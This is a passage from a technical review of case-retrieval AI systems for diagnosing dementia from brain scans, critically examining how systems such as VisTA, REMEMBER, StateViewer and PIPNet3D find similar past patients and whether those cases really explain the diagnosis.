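This loss doesn't reward the network for placing a scan of a severely shrunken hippocampus nearer to another severe case than to a mild one. The network may still capture some information about severity. BiomedCLIP may have learned it in earlier training, or mild cases may end up near the border with "Normal" because they are hard to classify. But a clinician can't assume that the top match has the same degree of atrophy as the patient.

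The team accepted this for a practical reason. When they trained VisTA on each image's own description instead, the share of test images it assigned to the right abnormality type fell from 74% to 48%. Those descriptions contain more detail, but 120 training images are probably too few for a network to learn which details matter. *VisTA* acknowledges that fixed texts may be too inflexible for complex or ambiguous abnormalities.

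REMEMBER's training combines the stock sentences with each image's original description. It also uses a public set of slices labelled by dementia severity. Training on MINDset alone produced embeddings that clustered by abnormality type but did not separate the stages of severity well. Training on the public set alone produced the reverse. A patient's nearest neighbours could therefore change with the training data even if the scan and the collection stayed the same.

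### How often the top match has the right label

In VisTA's error analysis, 14.71% of the top-ranked cases were wrong matches. The analysis used a version whose texts gave both the abnormality and the type of dementia, not the main version. The figure can't come from the 50 test images alone, because each error would add exactly 2 percentage points. It would fit 25 errors among all 170 MINDset images, or 5 among 34. If the team used all 170, the network had already trained on most of the queries, and its error rate on new patients would probably be higher.

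REMEMBER's evaluation treats each retrieved case's label as a guess at the query's label and scores the guesses with F1, which combines precision (the share of guesses for a category that are right) with recall (the share of the category's members that the guesses find). For the top match, F1 was 96.7% for abnormality type and 89.0% for dementia type. With ten retrieved cases, it was still above 92% and 84%, respectively.

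These scores are surprisingly high, because REMEMBER's final predictions reach an F1 of only 88.2% for abnormality type and 87.0% for dementia type. If the queries were the same test images, copying the label of the top match would have beaten the complete system. The later steps may make the predictions worse, or the queries may have included easier images, such as ones from the training set. The paper doesn't specify which images the team used as queries.

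Some agreement is also due to chance. If the queries and the collection both had the same mix of diagnoses as VisTA's test images, a case drawn at random would share the query's dementia type about 39% of the time.

Even perfect label agreement would be weak evidence of clinical similarity. A system could classify a scan as Alzheimer's disease, show any Alzheimer's case at random, and score as well on label agreement as it does on classification. That patient might be 20 years older and have much worse atrophy. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier retrieval research, arguing that diagnostic labels are too coarse to capture how individual brains differ. Another problem is that the VisTA and REMEMBER teams trained their encoders on the same kinds of label they later used to score the matches.

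In both systems, matches with the right label tended to have higher similarity scores than matches with the wrong one. Developers could therefore set a minimum score, below which the system would report that it had found no similar case. They would have to choose the minimum separately for each system, because training affects how high the scores usually are.

### When the most similar image shows a different disease

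Another way to judge retrieval is to ask specialists which cases they consider similar. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) did this with chest X-rays in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*. For each of ten query images, an experienced radiologist ranked ten other images by how similar they were to the query in the presence and severity of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The team repeated this for possible pneumonia with five queries.

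In one example, the X-ray that looked most like the query overall was the one the radiologist had ranked last. Most of a chest X-ray shows ribs, heart and healthy lung, so two images can match almost everywhere and still differ in the small area that matters. The same can happen with brain scans, since the hippocampus takes up little of the image.

Silva and colleagues then compared four retrieval methods with the radiologist's rankings. A standard formula for the structural similarity of two images, which involves no training, matched the rankings least closely for both conditions. Networks trained to detect the condition did better. The best method compared saliency maps of the X-rays instead of the X-rays themselves, which directed the search to the regions that had influenced the diagnosis. It agreed with the main radiologist about as well as other radiologists did.

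The networks had learned only from yes-or-no labels, so training on such labels can preserve some information about severity. However, the networks had 61,203 training images for pleural effusion and 18,226 for pneumonia, while VisTA had 120. Fifteen queries are also too few to establish how reliable the rankings are.

Neither *VisTA* nor *REMEMBER* reports a comparison with expert rankings. A team could make this comparison for dementia by asking neuroradiologists to rank reference cases by MTL atrophy and amount of WMH, then checking whether the system ranks them similarly.

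### What else the embedding can match

Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues trained NeuroCBIR without diagnostic labels. They taught the network to place scans of the same person close together, those of people with similar anatomy further apart, and those of people with different anatomy further apart still. In 97.2% of test queries, the top match was another scan of the same person. Some datasets make this easy because they contain repeat scans from a single session. In OASIS3, which has no such repeats, the figure was 93.6%.

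To find out what the embedding had captured besides identity, the team excluded the person's own scans and looked at the 500 nearest neighbours. In a collection of scans from healthy people over 50, they estimated a healthy person's age from the neighbours' ages with an average error of 4.3 years. Random embeddings gave an error of 5.2 years, so the embedding had captured a modest amount of information about age.

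When the team searched using only the left hippocampus, people with Alzheimer's disease matched healthy people about six years older. Clinicians would not see this age difference if the display left out the ages.

Using the neighbours' diagnoses to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for the three groups) of 56.3%, compared with 33% for guessing. The team also tested a version of the network without the part of the loss that pushes anatomically different people furthest away. It still found the same person among the top five matches in 99.3% of queries, but its accuracy on the diagnosis fell to 38.4%, little better than guessing. A network that reliably finds scans of the same person may therefore still be poor at finding people with the same diagnosis.

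Large structures, especially the white matter and the lateral ventricles (fluid-filled spaces inside the brain), had the most consistent influence on whole-brain similarity. The influence of the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex, both in the medial temporal lobe, varied more from query to query. Two brains might therefore match mainly because their ventricles are alike. NeuroCBIR lets the user search by any of 103 regions instead. Searching by the left amygdala, which lies next to the hippocampus, separated Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing with a balanced accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 76.7% for the whole brain.

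The shape of the head can also affect the result. Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues consider skull-stripping essential because the network could otherwise match faces rather than brains. But Tinauer and colleagues found that a network can use the outline left by skull-stripping as a shortcut.

Scanners leave traces in the images too. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, trained simple classifiers on embeddings from three brain-MRI networks to predict where each scan came from. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.9, while the highest score for age, sex or diagnosis was about 0.5. One of the three networks had random weights and did just as well, so the networks had not learned this from training. Even the original image, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, gave a score of 0.95. Differences in the patients' age, sex and diagnosis explained very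 little of the classifiers' success at predicting where scans came from.

The gap might be smaller for dementia. Rahbar's scans had not been skull-stripped, and they came from studies of autism, which is much harder to see on an MRI than advanced Alzheimer's disease. A classifier can also find traces of the scanner that barely affect cosine similarity. But in some networks the scanner's effect is large enough to shape the whole embedding. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) shows that scans of brain activity cluster by hospital in two widely used networks, and that the scans from one hospital with a different make of scanner are separate from the rest.

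Nieto-del-Amor and colleagues found that the scanner's make and field strength had almost no effect on how well NeuroCBIR found other scans of the same person. This is only partly reassuring, because if people usually returned to the same scanner, the traces it left in their images would have helped the system find them. The test doesn't show whether the matches with other people also tended to come from that scanner.

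Removing the traces may not be enough to make scans from different hospitals comparable. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested eight kinds of embedding on 17 public datasets. All eight distinguished the types of MRI image within a dataset, but most failed on a dataset new to the classifier. The difference between two types of image pointed in a different direction in each dataset, and four methods of removing the dataset's traces did not help. Luu and Tuchinov studied image type and patient sex rather than disease. If the same happens with atrophy, a shrunken hippocampus could change the embedding differently at each hospital, and a search across hospitals would miss good matches.

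MINDset's images come from books and websites, so a publisher's cropping or contrast could leave similar traces. Training on abnormality labels should suppress most irrelevant features, but not those that happen to correlate with a label, such as the style of a website that supplied most of the WMH images. The team could easily check for this by counting how often the top match comes from the same source as the query.

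### One slice or the whole brain

When a system searches with a single slice, the slice's position becomes another irrelevant feature that can affect the match. A slice near the top of the head doesn't contain the hippocampus, so it could match a healthy person's slice from the same height almost perfectly, even if the patient had severe MTL atrophy lower down. Tomoshige, Muraki and colleagues (2025) point out in *iCBIR-Sli* that many slices of a diseased brain show no signs of the disease, so searching with them would return unsuitable cases.

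The system uses all the slices. An encoder turns each one into an embedding, and the system joins the embeddings of neighbouring slices into blocks. It compares each block with two prototypes for that position in the brain, one for Alzheimer's disease and one for healthy people. It does this for slices in three directions, and classifies the scan as Alzheimer's disease if enough blocks in any one direction are closer to the Alzheimer's prototype.

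Tomoshige and colleagues compared this method with a retrieval system and a classifier, both of which process brain scans in three dimensions. The table gives the F1 scores on four test sets.

| Test set | All slices | 3D retrieval | 3D classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI2 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.820 |
| ADNI3 | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| OASIS | 0.832 | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| AIBL | 0.661 | 0.771 | 0.726 |

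On the first three sets, the slices did about as well as the whole volume. On AIBL, an Australian dataset, they did clearly worse, and about 64% of the people the system classified as having Alzheimer's disease were healthy. The system diagnoses the disease if slices from any one direction indicate it, which produces many false alarms, and only 45 of the 280 people had the disease. Slices from the side view alone scored 0.820, but nobody would have known in advance to choose that view.

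Tomoshige and colleagues call this "top-1 retrieval", although the system matches a scan with one of two prototypes, not with a past patient. The scores therefore measure how well the system classifies scans. They don't show whether an individual case from the collection would resemble the patient.

*Content-based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-inspired Re-ranking* (2025), a study of tumour scans, describes a way to use matches between slices to find similar patients. For each slice of the new scan, the system finds the 20 most similar slices in the collection. It then ranks past scans by how many matches each has. In dementia, however, matches for the many slices that look normal could outnumber matches for the few that show the hippocampus. It might help to give more weight to slices through the medial temporal lobe, or to search by region as NeuroCBIR does.

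Encoding the whole volume at once avoids the choice of slice, but it takes far more data and computing power. Training NeuroCBIR used scans from thousands of people, and part of the training needed about 63 gigabytes of graphics memory to process one brain at a time. To switch to this approach, VisTA and REMEMBER would need a new collection of cases as well as a new encoder, because MINDset has only one picture per case.

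## How retrieved cases become a diagnosis and a report

After a system finds the reference cases most similar to a new scan, it has to turn them into a diagnosis. The simplest design uses only the cases' labels. Other systems combine the cases with the new scan or pass them to a language model, and prototype networks don't use individual cases.

### Neighbour voting

The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives each retrieved case one vote for its own diagnosis, and the diagnosis with the most votes wins. Many versions weight the votes by similarity, so that a close match counts for more than a distant one. The score for a diagnosis c is then:

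score(c) = (sum of simᵢ over the neighbours with diagnosis c) / (sum of simᵢ over all k neighbours)

Here simᵢ is the cosine similarity between the new scan and neighbour i. Suppose a search with k = 5 returns these patients:

| Neighbour | Diagnosis | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dementia with Lewy bodies | 0.96 |
| 2 | Dementia with Lewy bodies | 0.94 |
| 3 | Alzheimer's disease | 0.62 |
| 4 | Alzheimer's disease | 0.60 |
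| 5 | Alzheimer's disease | 0.58 |

If each retrieved case gets one vote, Alzheimer's disease wins three to two. If the votes are weighted, dementia with Lewy bodies wins with 1.90 out of 3.70, or 51%. With k = 3, dementia with Lewy bodies wins under either rule. The diagnosis can therefore depend on settings the developers chose, and a clinician who saw only the winning diagnosis wouldn't know how close the vote was.

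The mix of cases in the collection also affects the diagnosis. If the collection has a hundred cases of Alzheimer's disease and two of corticobasal degeneration, the rarer disease can't get a majority of five votes, however closely those two patients resemble the new one. Developers can give cases of rare diseases more weight, but this also increases the effect of any wrong label among them.

Voting lets a clinician recalculate the result from the list of neighbours. If a later autopsy shows that one of those patients had a different disease, the hospital can correct the label, and the next vote will use the correction without any retraining.

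### StateViewer

StateViewer, a tool from the US hospital group Mayo Clinic, uses a form of neighbour voting to look for nine dementia syndromes on FDG-PET scans. Barnard, Botha and colleagues developed it with scans from 3,671 people with an average age of 68 (*An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework*, 2025). The participants came from three research studies and from routine care. Each had a scan within two and a half years of being diagnosed with one of the syndromes or classed as unimpaired.

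StateViewer doesn't need a neural network to describe a scan. According to Corriveau-Lecavalier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A model of brain function to predict tau across Alzheimer's disease*, the Mayo team applied principal component analysis to 1,000 randomly chosen scans. This standard statistical method finds the patterns along which the scans differ most. The team kept 150 of these patterns, which it calls eigenbrains, and can approximate any scan by adding them up in the right amounts:

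scan ≈ average scan + w₁ × pattern 1 + w₂ × pattern 2 + … + w₁₅₀ × pattern 150

The 150 amounts, w₁ to w₁₅₀, serve as an embedding. The analysis doesn't use the patients' diagnoses, so the patterns can reflect anything that makes scans differ, including age. But the amounts still contain information about disease. Corriveau-Lecavalier and colleagues used 50 of them to estimate how much tau 1,088 people had in each part of the brain. In a typical region, the estimates explained 71% of the variation between people, compared with 51% for a model based on age, sex, genetic risk, diagnosis and severity.

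StateViewer turns these numbers into a diagnosis with what Halamka and Cerrato, in *Deciphering the Puzzle of Dementia*, call a "modified" k-nearest-neighbour algorithm. Barnard and colleagues tested it by nested cross-validation. They repeatedly held back some participants, chose the settings using the rest, and then tested the system on those held back. Sensitivity was 0.89. The area under the curve was 0.93, which means the system gives a person with a syndrome a higher score than a person without it about 93% of the time.

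A Mayo Clinic press release reports that StateViewer helped researchers identify the dementia type in 88% of cases. According to *The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, StateViewer can list up to three diagnoses for a patient, depending on the thresholds that the user sets. If it lists both Alzheimer's disease and dementia with Lewy bodies for someone who has only Alzheimer's, it has still detected the Alzheimer's. A sensitivity of 0.89 therefore doesn't establish that the system singles out the correct syndrome almost nine times out of ten. A lower threshold would raise the sensitivity further but also cause more false alarms.

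Performance in other hospitals may be worse. Barnard and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were too uniform to represent some other populations. The unimpaired participants also came mainly from a population study, while the patients came from the clinic. Telling healthy volunteers from patients is probably easier than diagnosing people in a memory clinic, where even those without a neurodegenerative disease have come because of a problem. The team validated the system on scans from ADNI, but ADNI mostly enrolled people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, so the team couldn't use it to test most of the other syndromes.

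The neighbours' labels are also syndromes, or patterns of symptoms, which don't match diseases one-to-one. David Jones, who leads the project, told AARP that StateViewer focuses on brain function closely tied to symptoms, so dementias with different symptoms appear as different forms. It therefore treats posterior cortical atrophy as a separate syndrome from typical Alzheimer's disease, although Trudel and colleagues found that nearly all patients with posterior cortical atrophy have Alzheimer's pathology. Among the people with corticobasal syndrome whom Corriveau-Lecavalier and colleagues studied, 32% had amyloid in the brain and the rest did not. One syndrome can therefore have several causes, and five neighbours with the same syndrome might have had different diseases.

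### Spreading autopsy diagnoses to other scans

The same group has tried to make more use of its autopsies to predict the disease itself. *Prediction of neuropathology using the FDG‐PET based patient similarity network* (Zhang, Barnard and colleagues, 2025) linked each of 1,495 scans to its 20 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar scans. Only 204 of the patients had an autopsy. If these patients were spread evenly through the network, about three of a typical scan's 20 neighbours would come from them.

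The method gives each scan a score for every disease. For a scan without an autopsy, the score is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

uᵢ = (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ uⱼ) / (Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the score of scan i, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to neighbour j. Most neighbours' scores are also averages, so the computer has to solve all these equations at once. The actual diagnoses come from the autopsied patients and spread through the network from neighbour to neighbour.

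Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding one autopsy result at a time and predicting it from the others. They report high accuracy for Alzheimer's disease, Lewy body disease and one form of frontotemporal disease, but their conference abstract gives no figures. The method makes good use of scarce autopsies, but its results are harder to check than those of an ordinary vote. A patient's score may come largely from autopsied people several links away, whose scans need not look much like the patient's. A clinician who saw only the nearest neighbours could therefore miss the cases that contributed most to the score.

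### What StateViewer displays

*Mayo Clinic AI Tool Allows Rapid, Precise Identification of 9 Types* (Halsey, 2025) reports that StateViewer produces colour-coded brain maps highlighting the regions that match a particular disease pattern. According to an earlier Mayo Clinic announcement, the system also gives a probability for each diagnosis and compares the patient's scan with those of thousands of past patients. The clinic had confirmed those patients' diagnoses through extensive evaluations, including long-term research and autopsy studies. These confirmed diagnoses are a much stronger reference standard than MINDset's, though the announcement doesn't give the number of patients who had an autopsy.

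A doctor can compare the highlighted regions with the textbook pattern, and a reader study found that StateViewer helped clinicians tell two easily confused syndromes apart. But none of these accounts mentions a way to open the matched patients' scans and medical histories. Without one, the doctor can check whether the patient's scan fits the syndrome, but not whether the matched patients resemble this one or how they were diagnosed.

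### Attention over three cases

REMEMBER gives the labels of its retrieved cases less direct control. It passes them to a neural network, which learns from training examples how to use them. For each of the three cases, the system first joins four embeddings end to end:

zᵢ = [vᵢ, aᵢ, dᵢ, tᵢ]

The embedding of the case's image is vᵢ. The other three come from texts giving its abnormality type (aᵢ), its dementia label (dᵢ) and its original description (tᵢ). Each has 512 numbers, so zᵢ has 2,048. The system then makes a second copy of zᵢ, multiplies it by the case's similarity to the new scan, and feeds both copies through one layer of a network:

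eᵢ = ReLU(W [zᵢ, simᵢ · zᵢ] + b)

Training adjusts the settings W and b, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. *REMEMBER* calls the result, eᵢ, the evidence vector, which has 512 numbers. The second copy lets the network treat the same features differently in close and distant matches.

Next, the system decides how much each case should count. It transforms the new scan's embedding into a list of numbers called q, and transforms each evidence vector into a matching list, eᵢ′. The attention weight of case i is:

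αᵢ = exp(q · eᵢ′) / Σⱼ exp(q · eⱼ′)

If q · eᵢ′ came to 2, 1 and 0 for the three cases, their exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the attention weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Training determines how the system calculates these weights, so the second most similar case can get more weight than the most similar one. The weights always add up to 100%, even if none of the three cases resembles the patient. A weight of 67% therefore means only that the case counted for more than the other two, not that it is similar to the patient.

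The system uses the weights to average the three evidence vectors into one, and a final network makes the prediction:

ē = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + α₃e₃

prediction = network([v_q, ē])

Here v_q is the embedding of the new scan. The paper's appendix lists the final network's input size as 512 numbers, but v_q and ē together contain 1,024, so either that size is wrong or the paper omits a step that reduces them to 512.

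The final network receives both the new scan and the cases, so it can learn to classify the scan directly and almost ignore ē, or to mostly copy the cases' labels. The attention weights don't show which it does, because they only divide whatever influence the cases have among them. The system could also retrieve three Alzheimer's patients and predict another dementia, since nothing requires the diagnosis to agree with the cases. The team's own tests suggest that the cases make a modest difference.

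Training could also go wrong because *REMEMBER* retrieves its cases from MINDset's training images, and its final network learns from images in the same set. Unless the team removed each training image from its own search results, the top match would be the image itself, with the correct label attached. The network would then learn to rely on the top match far more than it should, because a new patient's scan is never in the collection. *PerFact* (2026), a system that writes reports on brain MRI scans, explicitly excludes each case from its own neighbours, but *REMEMBER* doesn't mention doing so.

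### A diagnosis without the cases

REMEMBER has a second way of reaching a diagnosis, called zero-shot. The system stores the embeddings of a few fixed sentences, called text anchors, and picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to that of the new scan. There are four anchors for abnormality type, three for the type of dementia and four for its severity. One of the abnormality anchors is "MRI image shows normal brain without evidence of significant structures or pathological changes." The method is not strictly zero-shot, because the encoder learned from labelled images paired with these same sentences.

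This calculation does not use the retrieved cases. The system finds them at the same time, using the same embedding of the new scan, and can list them with the result, so a clinician would need to know whether the diagnosis came from the calculation or from the retrieved cases.

The percentages need care as well. To turn the similarities into probabilities, *REMEMBER* uses this formula:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

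Here sₖ is the cosine similarity between the scan and anchor k. If the four similarities were 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the first anchor would clearly be the closest match, but its probability would be only 38%. Since cosine similarity lies between -1 and 1, none of the four anchors can get more than 71%. Contrastive training avoids this by dividing the similarities by a small temperature, but the formula for the diagnosis leaves the temperature out. If the system really works this way, a low percentage doesn't mean the diagnosis was uncertain.

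### Why an abnormal scan doesn't mean dementia

In the zero-shot route, REMEMBER classifies a patient as having dementia if the closest abnormality anchor is MTL atrophy, WMH or other atrophy, and as not having dementia if it is "normal".

This is clinically wrong, because a scan can't show whether someone's mental abilities have declined. Of the people without cognitive impairment whom Rennie and colleagues studied, 21% had more MTL atrophy than expected for their age and 14% had a high WMH load. If REMEMBER read their scans exactly as the experts did, it would diagnose dementia in between 21% and 35% of them, depending on how many had both signs. It would also diagnose dementia in anyone with mild cognitive impairment and a visible abnormality, although by definition these patients don't have dementia.

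The rule can also miss dementia. In the same study, 39% of Alzheimer's patients did not have abnormal MTL atrophy. Unless their scans showed some other abnormality, REMEMBER would classify them as not having dementia. It could also miss patients with dementia with Lewy bodies, whose MRI can look normal.

The rule can still do well on MINDset because textbooks and teaching websites seldom have a reason to publish an abnormal scan from a healthy person. Abnormal images and dementia labels therefore mostly go together in MINDset, though they would do so much less often in a memory clinic.

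The probability reported with this answer can contradict it. When "normal" is the closest anchor, *REMEMBER* defines the probability of dementia as 1 minus the scan's similarity to that anchor. If the similarity is 0.3, the system reports "no dementia" with a 70% probability of dementia. The separate prediction of dementia type can also contradict the answer. For example, a scan's closest abnormality anchor might be WMH, which the rule counts as dementia, while its closest dementia type is "non-dementia". *REMEMBER* describes no step to reconcile the two.

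The report a clinician receives lists the predicted abnormality, dementia type and severity with their percentages. A table below them gives the similarity, attention weight, labels and description of each of the three cases.

### Language models that use past records

A language model could in principle read the records of similar patients much as a doctor would, and explain how they bear on a new patient's case. *BRAINS* (Das Gupta, Morol and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved records to help Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, classify Alzheimer's disease. The system doesn't look at scans. Each patient's record contains age, sex, handedness, education, socioeconomic status, two measurements of brain and head size, and two clinical scores. The scores are the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of memory and thinking, and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a clinician's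 judgement of how severe a patient's dementia is.

BRAINS turns the new record into an embedding and searches a database for similar records. A second model re-ranks the results and keeps the best five. BRAINS then uses attention to compress all five into a single vector, which replaces a marker in the prompt, because long records would exceed the amount of text the language model can handle if they were pasted in directly.

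The language model never gets the five records as text, so it can't look up what happened to the third patient or quote that patient's MMSE score. If its explanation mentioned a particular past patient, the details might be invented. Das Gupta and colleagues call the output explainable but don't describe what a clinician would see.

The accuracy of the different versions was as follows:

| Version | Accuracy |
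|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without the standard clinical scores and brain measurements | 45.4% |
| Fine-tuned, with them | 60.0% |
| With one retrieved case | 71.2% |
| With two retrieved cases | 72.7% |
| BRAINS, with five compressed cases | 77.3% |

The paper's conclusion compares 77.3% with 45.4%, but the version that scored 45.4% had less information about the patient. The fairer comparison is with 60.0%, which still shows a gain of about 17 percentage points from retrieval and the changes made alongside it.

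It is unclear how much this gain matters, because the labels are partly based on the model's inputs. Das Gupta and colleagues sorted the 1,105 patients into categories "based on MMSE, CDR, and neuroimaging-derived metrics", and the model receives the MMSE and CDR scores. It may therefore be learning to reproduce the team's labelling rule. Retrieval would help with this even if the similar cases added no medical insight, since patients with similar scores would tend to have the same label. A clinician who has filled in the CDR has also already judged whether the patient has dementia and how severe it is.

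The categories (early-onset, late-onset, familial, sporadic and atypical Alzheimer's disease) are also odd. A patient can easily have late-onset disease that is also sporadic, meaning it doesn't run in the family. Neither the MMSE nor the CDR can show whether a case is familial. That requires a family history or a genetic test. There is no category for people without Alzheimer's disease, so the 77.3% doesn't measure how well the system detects it.

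### Newer models that look at the scan

Some systems from 2026 give a language model both the scan and material from other patients. *PerFact* first writes a sentence listing the facts it has detected in the new scan. It turns the sentence into an embedding, uses cosine similarity to find past patients with similar sentences, and can add their reports to the prompt. The prompt labels these as reports on similar earlier cases, not the current patient. This should make the model less likely to copy another patient's findings, but a clinician would need to see the retrieved reports next to the finished one to notice any copying.

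Searching by sentence lets people read why a case matched, which they can't do with an embedding of the image. But if the system fails to detect the WMH, the sentence won't mention them, and the search will look for patients without them. *PerFact* also searches only for cases in the same disease family as the new one. In a clinic, someone or something would have to choose the family first, and if that choice was wrong, all the retrieved cases would come from the wrong family.

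General-purpose models can also search for cases themselves. *GAZE* (2026) gives models that handle both images and text tools for examining a brain MRI. With these tools, the models can search PubMed, a database of medical papers, and look up published radiology images with captions. *GAZE* tests the models on NOVA, a set of 906 cases covering 281 rare conditions. Searching could improve a model's diagnosis but make it worse at marking where the abnormality was. The size and direction of this trade-off depended on the model.

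That result is worrying for anyone who hopes to check a diagnosis against the scan, because a model might name the right disease but point to the wrong place. *GAZE* also differs from StateViewer in the order of its steps, since its model first comes up with a possible diagnosis and then looks up published examples of that disease. These examples can help it reject a wrong diagnosis, but they are not independent support for the diagnosis, because a search for images of Alzheimer's disease will return them whatever disease the patient has.

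*EMAD* (2026) writes a report on an Alzheimer's assessment that links each claim to one of the patient's own clinical measurements and to a region of the patient's MRI. A clinician who reads that the hippocampus has shrunk can look at it on the scan, which makes individual findings easier to check than a retrieved case does. Because EMAD doesn't use past patients, the report gives no examples of others with the same findings, so the clinician has to know which diseases could cause them.

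### Learned prototypes

Prototype networks also draw on past patients, but they compare the new scan with prototypes learned from those patients rather than with any individual patient's scan. *PIPNet3D* (De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) adapts PIP-Net, an earlier network for ordinary pictures, to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from three-dimensional MRI.

The network processes the scan as a grid of small blocks. For each block, it calculates how strongly each prototype is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prototype might correspond to a shrunken hippocampus, for example, although nobody tells the network to learn that. The network keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the brain, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results for each diagnosis:

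score(c) = Σⱼ w_cj × pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the highest value of prototype j, and w_cj is how strongly that prototype counts towards diagnosis c. The weights are never negative, so a prototype can't count against a diagnosis. Suppose a scan scores 0.9 for a shrunken hippocampus and 0.5 for enlarged ventricles, which count towards Alzheimer's disease with weights of 4 and 2. It also scores 0.1 for a full-sized hippocampus, which counts towards "healthy" with a weight of 5. The totals are 4.6 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.5 for "healthy", so the network diagnoses Alzheimer's disease.

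The clinician can see which blocks of the patient's scan matched a prototype and how much each match added to the total. To show what a prototype means, developers can display the training scans in which it was strongest. Clinicians still have to interpret these scans, and they might disagree about what the scans have in common. The network's layers combine neighbouring values, so a block's value also depends partly on the tissue around it. The highlighted block may therefore not contain everything that affected the match.

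PIPNet3D was as accurate as a comparable network without prototypes. De Santi and colleagues identified some clinically irrelevant prototypes, and removing them did not reduce PIPNet3D's performance. Removing a prototype is easy because it only requires deleting a term from the sum. In StateViewer or REMEMBER, a developer who found that scans were matching on an irrelevant feature would have to change how the system computes similarity. But PIPNet3D still learned some irrelevant prototypes, and a clinically plausible one could be detecting something else in the same part of the brain.

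Their later network, PIMPNet, adds prototypical ages to the image prototypes. The cut-off for abnormal MTL atrophy depends on age, so clinicians would benefit from seeing whether age counted towards the diagnosis. In the same paper, De Santi and colleagues note that PIP-Net can flag scans unlike those in its training data, because every diagnosis scores near zero when no prototype is strongly present. A retrieval system needs a separate minimum similarity threshold to do this.

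## Whether the cases shown are the reason for the diagnosis

The cases listed under an AI's diagnosis may have determined it, contributed to it, or played no part in it. In neighbour voting, they determine the diagnosis, because the system only counts their labels. REMEMBER's evidence-guided version gives a final network both the cases and the new scan, so the cases can contribute, but how much depends on what the network has learned. Its zero-shot version chooses the diagnosis by comparing the scan with fixed sentences, and the cases only illustrate the result.

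Developers can show similar past cases alongside any model's diagnosis. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a system can present the most similar known examples as a justification even when another type of model made the prediction. *VisTA* describes its explanations as "tied directly to retrieved references", but *REMEMBER* groups VisTA with models that mostly match images with labels and can't integrate evidence from individual cases.

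### Mistaking an illustration for the reason

Suppose an AI diagnosed the 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease based on the outline that skull-stripping software had left around her brain, then looked up three Alzheimer's patients with a small hippocampus. Her doctor compares the four scans, agrees that the hippocampus is small in all of them, and accepts the diagnosis. The doctor has checked a reasonable argument for Alzheimer's disease, but the AI didn't use that argument, so it could misdiagnose the next patient with an equally small hippocampus.

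A doctor can also reject a diagnosis for a bad reason. If one of the three past patients turned out to have had vascular dementia, the doctor might reject the AI's diagnosis even though it didn't depend on that patient.

Treating the cases as a second opinion is also a mistake, because REMEMBER's zero-shot version uses the same embedding to choose the diagnosis and to find the cases. If the encoder misreads noise as white matter hyperintensities (WMH), the embedding will probably be close to both the sentence about WMH and past patients with WMH. The cases would then match the diagnosis because both came from the same error.

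### REMEMBER's ablations

An ablation removes part of a system to find out how much worse the system performs without it. The REMEMBER team did this for the evidence-guided prediction of abnormality type and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Part removed | Fall in F1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All retrieved evidence | 3.25 |
| The cases' abnormality labels | 3.11 |
| The cases' images | 2.57 |
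| Similarity scores | 2.29 |
| The cases' original descriptions | 2.10 |
| Attention, with the evidence vectors joined end to end instead | 1.25 |

The complete system had an F1 of 88.2%, so it would score about 85% with the new scan alone. Removing just the abnormality labels lowered the score almost as much as removing all the evidence, which suggests that the past patients' images and descriptions helped little without the labels.

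The cases also changed the kinds of error the system made, raising recall by 9.97 points and lowering precision by 3.99. Going by the main results, recall rose from about 80% to 90% and precision fell from about 90% to 86%. *REMEMBER* interprets this as finding more abnormal scans, a trade that doctors often want. But these averages give equal weight to all four categories, including "normal", and the test set seems to have only 50 images. In a category with five test images, two more correct answers would raise average recall by 10 points.

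Adding the past cases to the new scan did not significantly improve the assessment of dementia severity. The team suspects that the cases contain too little information about disease stage. If a report gives "mild dementia" and lists three past patients below it, those patients therefore provide little or no support for "mild".

These results show that the cases add little information about abnormality type, but they don't show that the network ignores the cases. The system chooses cases because they resemble the new scan, so much of what they contain is also in the scan. A network trained with the cases might rely on them heavily, even if one trained without them learns to get the same information from the scan. The paper doesn't specify whether the team retrained the network for each ablation. The cases could also have changed the answer for some patients without changing the average much.

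The cases may matter more for diagnosing the type of dementia. Accuracy on this task was 42% for the zero-shot version and 86% for the evidence-guided one. However, the evidence-guided version also has a final network trained on labelled diagnoses, and this training could account for much of the gain. *REMEMBER* reports "similar trends" when evidence was removed in this task but gives no figures, so the cases' share of the gain is unknown.

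### Why an attention weight doesn't measure influence

REMEMBER's report template describes the attention weight as a measure of how much each case contributes to the prediction. In its sample report, the three cases have weights of 57%, 36% and 7%. The system applies these weights to evidence vectors that a network computed from the cases, then combines the result with the new scan. A case's influence therefore also depends on what its vector contains and how the final network uses it.

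The table shows how misleading the weights could be in a simple, hypothetical final network that adds up the contributions to an Alzheimer's score. The effects are invented.

| Input | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 57% | +0.2 | +0.11 |
| Case 2 | 36% | +0.3 | +0.11 |
| Case 3 | 7% | −4.0 | −0.28 |
| New scan | None | +3.0 | +3.00 |

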